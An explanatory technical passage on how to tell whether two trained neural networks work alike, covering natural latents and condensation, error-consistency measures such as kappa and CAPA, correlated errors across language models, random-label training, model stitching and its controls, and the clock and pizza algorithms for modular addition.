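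The exception may matter more than "probability zero" suggests, because that probability is for weights spread evenly over all possible values, and training favours particular ones. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptional weights, but they haven't ruled it out. In the approximate version, the error can grow with each layer you go back. If the error can double at each layer, the squared error can grow by a factor of 1,024 over five layers.

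An experiment that the paper reproduces is consistent with this account. Linear predictivity between AlexNet-like networks with different seeds was high before each nonlinearity, dropped after it, and recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the recovery as the removal of activity specific to each seed.

CKA can be low even when units match perfectly, because one network may contain several copies of a unit that the other has only once. Unlike linear regression, CKA can't discount the copies. Merging duplicate units before computing CKA would remove this difference. In transformers, the theory predicts matching units inside the attention and feedforward parts, but not in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Looking for matching units in the residual stream could therefore miss real agreement elsewhere.

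### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, starts from the data instead of the network. It considers two models that make the same predictions about some observed variables but explain them with different latent variables (unobserved quantities inside each model). It gives conditions under which one model's latent variables must be a function of the other's.

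Take an example from Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*. A coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words then comes at random from that topic's pair, which is "cat" and "dog" or "hammer" and "saw". The topic meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once one knows the topic, the words are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: any single word is enough to identify the topic.

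A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Any other latent that mediates the dependence between the words must then contain the topic.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose that either of two observations, X₁ or X₂, determines a latent R, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given another model's latent M. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given M. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if R has a single value for each value of M. R is therefore a function of M.

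Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee to cover every possible model. The other model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since both choices satisfy mediation. To be a function of the other model's latent in either case, a latent must be readable from each observation alone.

The theorem tolerates small errors in both conditions, measured in bits. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the majority result of one batch nearly always matches that of the other, leaving only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty on average. The coin's bias must therefore approximately determine the majority result. But the error bound grows with the number of observed variables, so 1,000 rolls of a die give a poor bound when treated as 1,000 variables and a much better one when treated as two groups of 500.

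Small differences between the two models' predictions can be more serious, because they sometimes allow the conclusions to fail badly. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that two models can have unrelated representations even when the KL divergence between them is tiny. An older version of the theory allowed latents that can be recovered only up to random noise, and its guarantees are weaker. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a published proof about approximate redundancy for that version after others found an error.

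To apply the theory to two zero-loss networks, one would have to show that their hidden activity satisfies mediation for some choice of observed variables. A classifier's hidden layer doesn't automatically do so, because the classifier predicts labels and needn't model how the parts of an image depend on each other. Many distributions also have no interesting natural latent. Even when the theorem applies, the translation it guarantees can be any function, however complicated, so two networks could satisfy the theorem and still have a low CKA or R².

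### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a comparable agreement theorem for models with many latents. Each latent has a scope, which is the set of observed variables it helps to reconstruct. Answering a question about some of those variables requires reading every latent whose scope includes any of them. A model is better the fewer bits this takes in total, counting only what each latent adds to those with wider scopes. The total can never be lower than the information in the variables themselves.

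In Kirchner's example, the topic takes 1 bit and choosing a word within a topic takes another. One model stores the three words separately. A better one stores the topic once, with all three words in its scope. A third gives the topic too narrow a scope, only words 2 and 3, so it has to store word 1 in full.

| Question | Lowest possible cost | Words stored separately | Topic with full scope | Topic with narrow scope |
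|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The model with the full-scope topic is a perfect condensation, because it reaches the lowest possible cost for every question. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree in the following sense. For any scope, the latents with that scope or a wider one in either condensation together determine those in the other. An approximate version of this agreement theorem allows for information that has leaked into latents with neighbouring scopes. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case.

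Demski notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible, and addition modulo 113 is an example. If the two inputs are independent and every value is equally likely, any two of the three numbers (the inputs and their sum) are independent, but together they determine the third. In a perfect condensation, each variable in a latent's scope must be enough on its own to recover that latent. Independent variables can't both reveal the same information, so there is nothing to put in a shared latent. Storing all three numbers separately takes 20.5 bits, although together they contain only 13.6 bits of information. The exact agreement theorem therefore doesn't apply to these variables, even though modular addition is a standard test case for zero-loss networks.

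The correspondence between latents is also looser when condensation is imperfect. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) outlines conditions for "almost perfect" condensation. If the latents in both models have sufficiently different scopes, they should correspond one to one. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one model should determine each latent in the other. For instance, two models of a random walk might divide it at different points, so that a latent in one model has no exact counterpart in the other but is determined by a few of the other model's latents together. A method that only pairs single units or features could miss this kind of agreement. Eisenstat says that theorems like these can be proved, but that the theory still needs less artificial examples.

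Kirchner computed condensation scores for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2 small. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a large set of rarely active features, scored better than principal components on artificial data and children's stories. Principal components did better when the shared information was a choice among 50 words, which a few yes-or-no features can't cover well if each detects a single word. The score can therefore distinguish between ways of describing a layer. Kirchner didn't test whether two good descriptions agree, and calls this the biggest gap in the work. The proposed test is to train two sparse autoencoders from different seeds and check whether their features and scopes correspond.

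## Comparing networks through noise and errors

Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that two networks work alike. Two networks may both label a photograph of a cat "cat" only because it shows a cat, but that can't explain why both would label it "frog". Some shared mistakes still occur by chance. Zero-loss networks make no mistakes on their training data, so the comparison has to use mistakes made on other inputs or by other versions of the networks.

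### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency (κ), which uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two networks agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

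κ is 0 on average for unrelated errors, 1 if both networks miss exactly the same items, and negative if they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

Suppose two networks each get 90 of 100 items right, and are both right or both wrong on 90 items. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The networks share five of their ten errors each, whereas independent errors would overlap on one item on average.

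If both networks score perfectly, the observed and expected agreement are both 1, so κ is 0/0, which is undefined. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if only one network is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. They also show that when the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of results that one network would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it otherwise erred independently. This share is 44% in the example.

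Two networks can also get this number without copying. If both always get 80 of the items right and have an independent, even chance on each of the other 20, they also miss ten each and share five errors on average. A κ of 0.44 could therefore mean only that the same items are hard for both.

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. If one network scores 95% and the other 80%, κ can't exceed 0.35, even if the weaker network misses everything the stronger one misses. Estimates of κ are also imprecise when the sample is small. Klein and colleagues recommend resampling the items with replacement many times, recalculating κ each time and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, this range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for networks close to perfect accuracy.

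Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. In all three experiments, networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other, despite large differences in the networks' architecture. κ between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data of this kind and found that the gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between individual networks were not statistically significant.

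Similar errors don't prove that two systems use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. But they argue that two systems with the same strategy must make similar errors. This is probably too strict for retrained networks. Two networks could use the same features and still disagree on borderline images because their weights differ slightly.

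### Using the wrong answers themselves

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one network answers "frog" and the other "truck". Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as κ, but with

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

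expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over questions of 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two networks give to option o, and the sum runs over the k options. The terms p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the networks give to the correct option. Observed agreement is the chance that the networks pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The factor 1/(k − 1) is the chance that two wrong answers coincide when all wrong options are equally likely.

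In the 100-item example, suppose there are four options and both networks are certain of every answer. CAPA is 0.46 if the five shared errors are always the same wrong option and 0.20 if they never are, while κ is 0.44 either way. (Goel and colleagues say that κ is 1 for two models that are always wrong, but the expected agreement is then 1 as well, so κ is again 0/0.)

CAPA can be low even for identical networks if their predictions are uncertain. For example, if two copies of a network give the correct option a probability of 60% and the only other option 40% on every question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. It is therefore worth also reporting how often the networks' top answers match.

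### Shared errors in language models

The largest studies of shared errors compare language models. Ordinary language models do not reach zero training loss, but there are many such models, and they make enough mistakes to compare.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set, which mostly had ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for models of similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for company and size.

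The random baseline is probably too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the others 15% each, two models that choose independently will agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% agreement could come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The differences between pairs of models are harder to explain this way, although two accurate models will both be wrong mainly on difficult questions, which may have more tempting wrong options.

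Goel and colleagues looked into that possibility. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, but it was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

Two more recent papers report similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini judges. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was 0.07. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of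 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody expects makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

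The format of a test can also create shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions, and it depended mainly on one small model. The part of this effect that comes from guessing disappears if a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly in every rotation.

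### Bad labels and ambiguous items

If a test label is wrong, two networks that both give the true answer will appear to share an error, which can raise κ considerably. Suppose two networks each have a true accuracy of 95% and their real mistakes are unrelated, but 5% of the test labels are wrong. If neither network's answer ever matches a wrong label, both have a measured accuracy of about 90%, and κ is 0.49, which is higher than in the earlier example.

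Label errors matter much more in some datasets than in others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies tests of identifying a word's meaning in a given sentence. Correcting the test labels in several steps raised frontier language models' scores by ten points, so many of their apparent errors came from the labels. But *The Shared Word* (2026) found almost no such problem in Dutch puzzles where one word must fit three clues. Annotators checked 532 answers marked wrong that had each occurred at least six times, and found that only three should have counted as correct.

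One should inspect shared errors by hand before interpreting them, starting with items on which many different networks give the same "wrong" answer, because the label itself may be wrong. One should also check for ambiguous items, because a photograph of both a cat and a dog can produce the same error in networks that work quite differently. Tasks with exact answers, such as addition modulo 113, avoid both problems.

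Errors in the training labels are harder to deal with. If a training set labels most wolves as huskies, every network that fits it well will probably mislabel new wolves too. Even if the test labels are correct, these shared errors come from the training data, and the networks may recognise wolves in different ways.

### Getting mistakes from zero-loss networks

There are several ways to make a zero-loss network produce errors, and each changes something besides the fit.

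| Source of errors | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | The comparison now concerns generalisation, and accurate networks make few errors |
| Corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy images | Errors also depend on how well each network tolerates that corruption |
| Shifted inputs, such as silhouettes | Features that the networks normally use may be missing |
| Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The weights differ, and the network has not finished fitting the data |
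| Smaller models | Capacity differs, and the smaller model may solve the task in another way |

Held-out inputs are the simplest choice because they resemble the training data and require no changes to the networks. However, a network with 99% accuracy makes only 100 errors on 10,000 test images, which leaves few errors to compare. Held-out inputs can also miss a difference completely. For example, held-out pairs of equal numbers can't distinguish a network that copies the first number from one that copies the second, because their outputs differ only when the numbers are unequal.

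Geirhos and colleagues also used altered images, because people and networks both scored about 96% on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare. Researchers can adjust the strength of a corruption until there are enough errors. Klein and colleagues recommend inputs on which the reference system is right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results even if the other system has a different accuracy. But a corruption strong enough to halve a network's accuracy may also change how it reaches its answers. Both networks should receive the same corrupted images, including the same random noise.

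Earlier checkpoints are useful because they make errors on the training examples themselves. However, *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that networks learn the examples of real datasets in a similar order. Two checkpoints with 90% accuracy will therefore tend to miss the same late-learned examples, so a high κ is expected and may reflect which examples are hard. This κ also describes the networks before they finish fitting the data, and the last few examples may be the ones they memorise differently.

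Smaller models make many errors, but these are only indirect evidence about larger networks. Two small networks may both misclassify an image because neither has the capacity to fit an unusual case, which doesn't show how two larger networks would handle it. Pruning a zero-loss network can also introduce errors that come from the pruning method itself.

A third network that fits the same training data but has a different architecture is a useful control for all of these comparisons. If two retrained networks share no more errors with each other than with the third, their shared errors probably depend mostly on the training data and the test items.

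### Networks that fit random labels

Researchers can also compare zero-loss networks by adding noise to the training labels. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018), five networks learned CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five learned it with one shared set of random labels. Both groups reached nearly zero training loss. The researchers compared every pair of networks on the training images, layer by layer, using the CCA variant PWCCA.

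In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, perhaps because any image network needs to detect edges. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more alike than those trained on random labels. The random-label networks were no more like each other than like the true-label networks. The difference between the groups suggests that the real relation between images and labels made the true-label networks more alike.

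At the output, both groups agreed almost completely on the training images, but only the true-label networks also agreed on test images.

The result is historically important, but PWCCA did badly in later tests with known answers. Part of the result also conflicts with the ReSi benchmark, for which Klabunde and colleagues trained five networks at each level of label noise. CKA and SVCCA separated these groups perfectly for ResNet18, which is possible only if networks trained on random labels are more similar to each other than to networks trained on true labels. The two studies used different measures and architectures, and either difference could explain the conflict.

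Later work supports the broader claim. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared networks in a different way and summarised their findings as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared the outputs of 20 networks for each type of data, rather than their representations. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both training and test images. Networks trained on the same random labels eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on.

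Attri and Guth also report that a network trained on random labels is equally likely to predict any of the ten classes for a test image, depending on its random start. Two such networks would therefore agree on only about a tenth of new images. This rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which every network measures distance in the same way and gives a new image the label of its nearest training image.

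Fitting random labels also changes the hidden layers. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compared hidden layers trained on random labels with random features, the activity of a hidden layer whose weights stay random. Nearest neighbours among the random features predicted which inputs were close in the random-label network better than that network's neighbours predicted which were close among the random features. By this measure, a hidden layer trained to fit random labels perfectly held less information than an untrained one.

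### Two networks, two noisy samples

Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks with more similar representations had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96 between PWCCA distance and accuracy. This suggested that similarity between training runs might predict generalisation without a test set. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, show that similarity does not always predict generalisation. However, their networks were trained on different data, so the results don't carry over directly to retraining on one dataset.

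The researchers start with a linear task. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its target is w·x plus noise, where w is a fixed list of weights called the teacher. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Two linear networks with one hidden layer start from small random weights and learn from the same teacher, but each has its own n training inputs and its own noise. The researchers then give both networks the same test inputs and compare their hidden layers.

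Their measure, conditional copula entropy (CCE), shows how well closeness in one layer predicts closeness in the other. In practice, one computes it as follows:

1. For each of N test inputs, find its nearest neighbour in the first network's layer.
2. Find that neighbour's rank in the second network's layer, where 1 means nearest and N − 1 means farthest.
3. Divide the possible ranks into M equal bins, with M about √N, and let pᵢ be the share of ranks in bin i.
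4. Calculate CCE ≈ log M + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If the layers are unrelated, the ranks spread evenly and CCE is 0. If four bins hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the ranks, CCE is 0.45. CCE ignores rotations and uniform scaling, and it can be higher in one direction than in the other. Umar and Laio prefer it to CKA and SVCCA because it doesn't assume a linear relation between the layers.

In the linear networks, training from small weights makes every hidden unit compute the same weighted sum of the inputs, apart from scale. CCE then depends only on the correlation ρ between the two networks' weighted sums:

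CCE = −½ log(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

With α = n/d, the number of training examples per input dimension, the correlation for large n and d is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

The table gives values for an SNR of 1, with test errors from the paper's formula in multiples of the noise variance.

| α | Can the network fit every noisy target? | ρ | Test error |
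|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | yes | 0.08 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | no | 0.09 | 11.0 |
| 2 | no | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The correlation falls to zero at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every target. Near this point, the training inputs hardly vary along some directions, so fitting the noise requires very large weights along them. For example, if an input's component along such a direction is 0.1 and the noise adds 1 to the target, the weight has to change by 10. Each network has its own noise, so these large changes are unrelated across networks, and they outweigh what both have learned from the teacher. The noise averages out when there are many more examples, and the network can fit it using smaller weights when there are far fewer.

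Having few examples limits the correlation in another way. A network with n < d examples can learn the teacher's weights only along the n directions that its inputs span, and two independent samples share on average a fraction n/d of those directions. This explains the factor α in the second formula. (The theorem itself assumes that both samples vary along the same principal directions, which would make the factor cancel. The formula with the factor still matched simulations with 200 input dimensions.)

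If both linear networks had the same inputs and the same noisy targets, training from very small weights would lead both to the same overall map, so ρ would be 1 at every sample size, with no dip. The dip therefore shows how strongly the learned function depends on the sample, not how much two networks can differ when they fit the same data.

Two related layers can also have a CCE near zero. In the linear case, CCE is only 0.02 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.43 when ρ is 0.9.

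### Nonlinear networks and generalisation

The pattern was similar in ReLU networks with 200 inputs and 20 hidden units. CCE rose with the SNR and dipped sharply when the number of examples was close to the number of weights, about 4,000. The dip didn't reach zero, so the networks still had something in common at the threshold.

Umar and Laio then trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, using between 100 and 25,000 images for each network. To vary the noise, they replaced a fraction of the training labels with random ones. More label noise made the last hidden layers less alike, and CCE was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. Results on MNIST were similar. The two networks in each CIFAR-10 pair started from the same weights, which may have made them more alike than fully independent networks would be.

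These results separate similarity from generalisation. In the table, the networks with α = 0.1 and α = 2 have almost the same test error, but the correlation is 0.05 in one case and 0.50 in the other. Going from α = 0.1 to 0.5 makes the networks more alike and the test error worse. (A test error of 2 is no better than always answering 0, so these are not impressive networks.)

Umar and Laio instead emphasise a comparison between tasks with different SNRs. A higher SNR gives more similar networks both above the threshold, where the test error stays the same, and well below it, where the error rises. The rise is partly due to scale, because they raise the SNR by making the teacher's weights larger, which also makes the targets vary more. At α = 0.5, the error rises from 2.5 to 4.5 when the SNR goes from 1 to 5, but as a share of the targets' variance it falls from 1.25 to 0.75, so the comparison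 at a fixed SNR is better evidence.

Umar and Laio also trained a linear and a ReLU network on the same data. The linear network had the lower test error at most sample sizes, as expected with a linear teacher. But neighbours in the ReLU layer predicted neighbours in the linear layer better than the reverse. They attribute this to the greater expressive power of nonlinear networks. The linear layer is also at a disadvantage because all its units compute the same weighted sum, so it can represent two inputs identically even if they differ in every other respect.

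## Testing whether two networks use the same mechanism

Two networks can have similar representations and make similar errors while computing their answers differently. Testing whether they use the same mechanism requires intervening on the networks or examining their weights. One way to intervene is to connect part of one network to part of the other and see whether the combination still works.

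### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, feeds the early layers of one network (the sender) into the late layers of another (the receiver). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it as follows:

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks and choose a layer.
2. Run each input through the sender up to that layer.
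3. Pass the resulting activity through a small connector, usually a linear map plus a constant, and into the receiver's next layer.
4. Train only the connector, so that the combined network does the task as well as possible.
5. Subtract the receiver's own test error from the combined network's test error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

In image networks, the connector applies the same linear map at every position in the picture. It can mix the features at each position but can't move information between positions.

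Stitching tolerates many harmless differences between networks. The connector can undo a reordering or rescaling of units and, as Bansal and colleagues point out, ignore useless features that would lower CKA.

Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random starts, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. When they stitched two ImageNet networks, one trained with labels and the other mostly without, accuracy fell by at most about 5 points. It fell much more when the network supplying the early layers was untrained, especially when the networks were joined at later layers, so the connector alone can't explain the small drops between trained networks. They concluded that SGD favours solutions with essentially the same internal representations, even though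 a large network can fit its training data perfectly in a vast number of ways that could each work differently.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently found much the same with three other image networks. Their worst stitch between two ResNet-20 networks still had 80% of the receiver's accuracy. They also found that successful stitches could have quite different CKA scores.

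### Why a successful stitch can mislead

Networks A and B from the earlier examples show the problem. A's only hidden activity, h, is the label (1 or −1), while B has a hidden unit for each input. With a connector that turns h into (h, 0, 0, 0), the combined network labels every input correctly, although A passes on only the label. For half of the inputs, B's late layers receive (−1, 0, 0, 0), which B's own hidden layer never produces on the training inputs.

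Something similar can happen in the late layers of any classifier that fits its training data well. After neural collapse, the training images of ten classes form ten equidistant points. A linear map plus a constant can send these points to any ten other points, including ones that the receiver classifies correctly. The stitch then succeeds regardless of how the sender distinguished the classes.

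Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using networks that relied on different information by design. They added coloured backgrounds to handwritten digits, with one colour per digit, and compared a network that relied on colour with one that relied on shape. The colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every layer, with higher accuracy than the shape network had alone.

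In that experiment, the colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a sender on plain colour patches and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, again training and testing the connector only on colour patches. The receiver's accuracy on digits was 99.0%, and the combined network's accuracy on colours was 100% at every layer. Even random noise worked as a sender, as long as the noise for each class formed a separate cluster.

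The experiments also included larger networks, such as one trained to recognise birdsong and one trained on "stylised" photographs, in which local texture no longer indicates the class. The table gives the accuracy of the combined network for connectors at three depths.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver's reference accuracy | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
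| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 76% | 5% | 97% | 100% |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 78% | 15% | 25% | 88% |
| ImageNet network into stylised network | 60% | 58% | 62% | 74% |
| Stylised network into ImageNet network | 76% | 11% | 18% | 49% |

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches succeed mainly because the senders' activity forms well-separated clusters. When they made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. Most of these experiments differ from ordinary stitching because the connector learned a task that the receiver had never seen. But the first colour experiment used the ordinary procedure and was just as misleading.

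### Matching activations directly

Direct matching is an alternative that trains the connector without the task. It uses least squares to fit the connector's output to the receiver's own activity at the chosen layer. One can then report both how closely the activity matches and how accurate the combined network is.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two approaches using ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first tested whether each layer was most similar to itself, then whether it was most similar to the corresponding layer of another network.

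| Measure | Layer matches itself | Layer matches its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 64% | 35% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66% |
| Direct matching, scored by closeness of activity | 100% | 93% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% |

More than a third of layers were more similar to another layer of the same network than to themselves when measured by ordinary stitching. All four measures found the right counterpart less often in vision transformers, between 10% and 35% of the time.

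Balogh and Jelasity suspected that connectors trained on the task produce activity the receiver never normally has, as in the A and B example. They trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activity. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate stitched from normal activity, even when the combined network was very accurate. With direct matching, combined networks that were highly accurate also had normal-looking activity.

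Even with direct matching, the connector may pass on only the label. For A and B, the best connector sends the two labels to (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). B's output is then correct for every input, although the R² from A to B is only 1/3. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layers are interchangeable, but the low R² shows how much of B's detail is missing.

Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises differences in activity that don't affect the receiver's later layers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the connector must make the receiver's later layers, up to the one before the output, behave as they normally would.

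### Controls for zero-loss networks

A connector between two layers of 512 channels has about 263,000 parameters, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training labels, so the connector could memorize them. One should therefore train it on some of the training images and score it on the rest. Both zero-loss networks classify all the training images correctly, so any error on them comes from the stitch. Images that neither network was trained on need a separate score, because the networks make their own mistakes on them.

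It also helps to replace the sender or the labels, which adds to the ladder of controls for similarity scores:

| Control | What a low penalty would mean |
|---|---|
| Receiver stitched into itself | The connector's training works, as it should |
| Untrained sender | The connector and the receiver can do the task from almost any features of the input |
| Random clusters, one per label | Label information alone is enough at this layer |
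| Trained sender, with every label shifted by one | The connector can reassign classes freely |
| Sender fitted to random labels | The sender's features needn't depend on the real task |

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also uses the untrained sender to measure unwanted learning by the connector. It derives an upper limit on the stitching error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. For the last control, the connector and the combined network should use the true labels.

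The random clusters are probably the most useful control for zero-loss classifiers. If they stitch as well as the trained sender, success at that layer is no evidence of how the sender found the labels. Smith and colleagues found that the clusters failed when stitched in before the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, so a successful stitch there would be more informative. They warn, however, that longer training might have made the clusters work there too.

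Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity think ordinary stitching can show that two layers are not functionally similar, because the stitch fails even though training can adjust the connector to exploit the receiver. Smith and colleagues object that training may have failed to find a connector that works. A failure is stronger evidence if the receiver can easily be stitched to itself, and if the stitch still fails with several learning rates and with a connector initialized by direct matching.

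### Intervening on the same step in both networks

A stitch can work perfectly even between networks with different mechanisms. For example, in the first section's pair of networks trained on equal numbers, one network outputs the first number and the other outputs the second. Their hidden layers are identical, so stitching one into the other does not worsen performance on the training data, but setting a hidden unit to zero affects their outputs differently.

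A causal intervention here changes a chosen part of the network while keeping the input fixed. To compare two networks, we first decide which parts correspond, for instance by direct matching, and then make the same change in both. The simplest change is to set a part's activity to zero. A more specific one replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. If a layer is supposed to hold the sum of two numbers, inserting its activity for 3 + 4 while the network processes 1 + 1 should change the answer from 2 to 7.

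If removing corresponding parts from two networks changes their outputs differently, those parts have different roles. If the outputs change in the same way, this supports a shared mechanism, but only for the parts and inputs tested. Setting a unit to zero to remove it can also give it an abnormal value, and a spare copy elsewhere in the network may hide the effect of the removal.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

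Modular addition is a good test case because researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm from a trained network. Nanda and colleagues found that certain networks use an algorithm now called the clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks with a similar structure often use a different algorithm, called the pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. For addition modulo 12, the number a sits at an angle of 30° × a, so 8 is at α = 240° and 6 is at β = 180°. Their coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0).

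The clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0.5

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = 0.87

This is the point at 60°, which represents 2, the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is directly opposite, at 30°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza. The network therefore has to recognise the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on.

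The two algorithms also differ in how strongly they support the right answer. If γ is the angle of a possible answer, the logits from one ideal circle are

clock: cos(α + β − γ)

pizza: |cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

The clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for every pair. The pizza gives it a logit of 1 for 1 + 1, 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. Networks can compensate for these low logits by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

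The paper used these differences to tell the algorithms apart, with two measures:

- Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. In an ideal pizza it is 0, because the difference determines the logit. In a clock network it should be much higher, since whatever variation remains has little to do with the difference.
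- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two numbers' internal codes. It is the average cosine between the two gradients. In a pizza the cosine is always 1, because only the sum of the two codes matters. In an ideal clock it is cos(α − β), which is 0.5 for 8 and 6 and averages 0 over all pairs.

A direct intervention would also distinguish them. Suppose we halve the coordinates of the second number, 6. The clock's products all halve, so the result still points at 60° and the answer is still 2. In the pizza, the midpoint moves towards 8, to an angle of about 221°. Doubling this gives about 82°, which is closest to 3.

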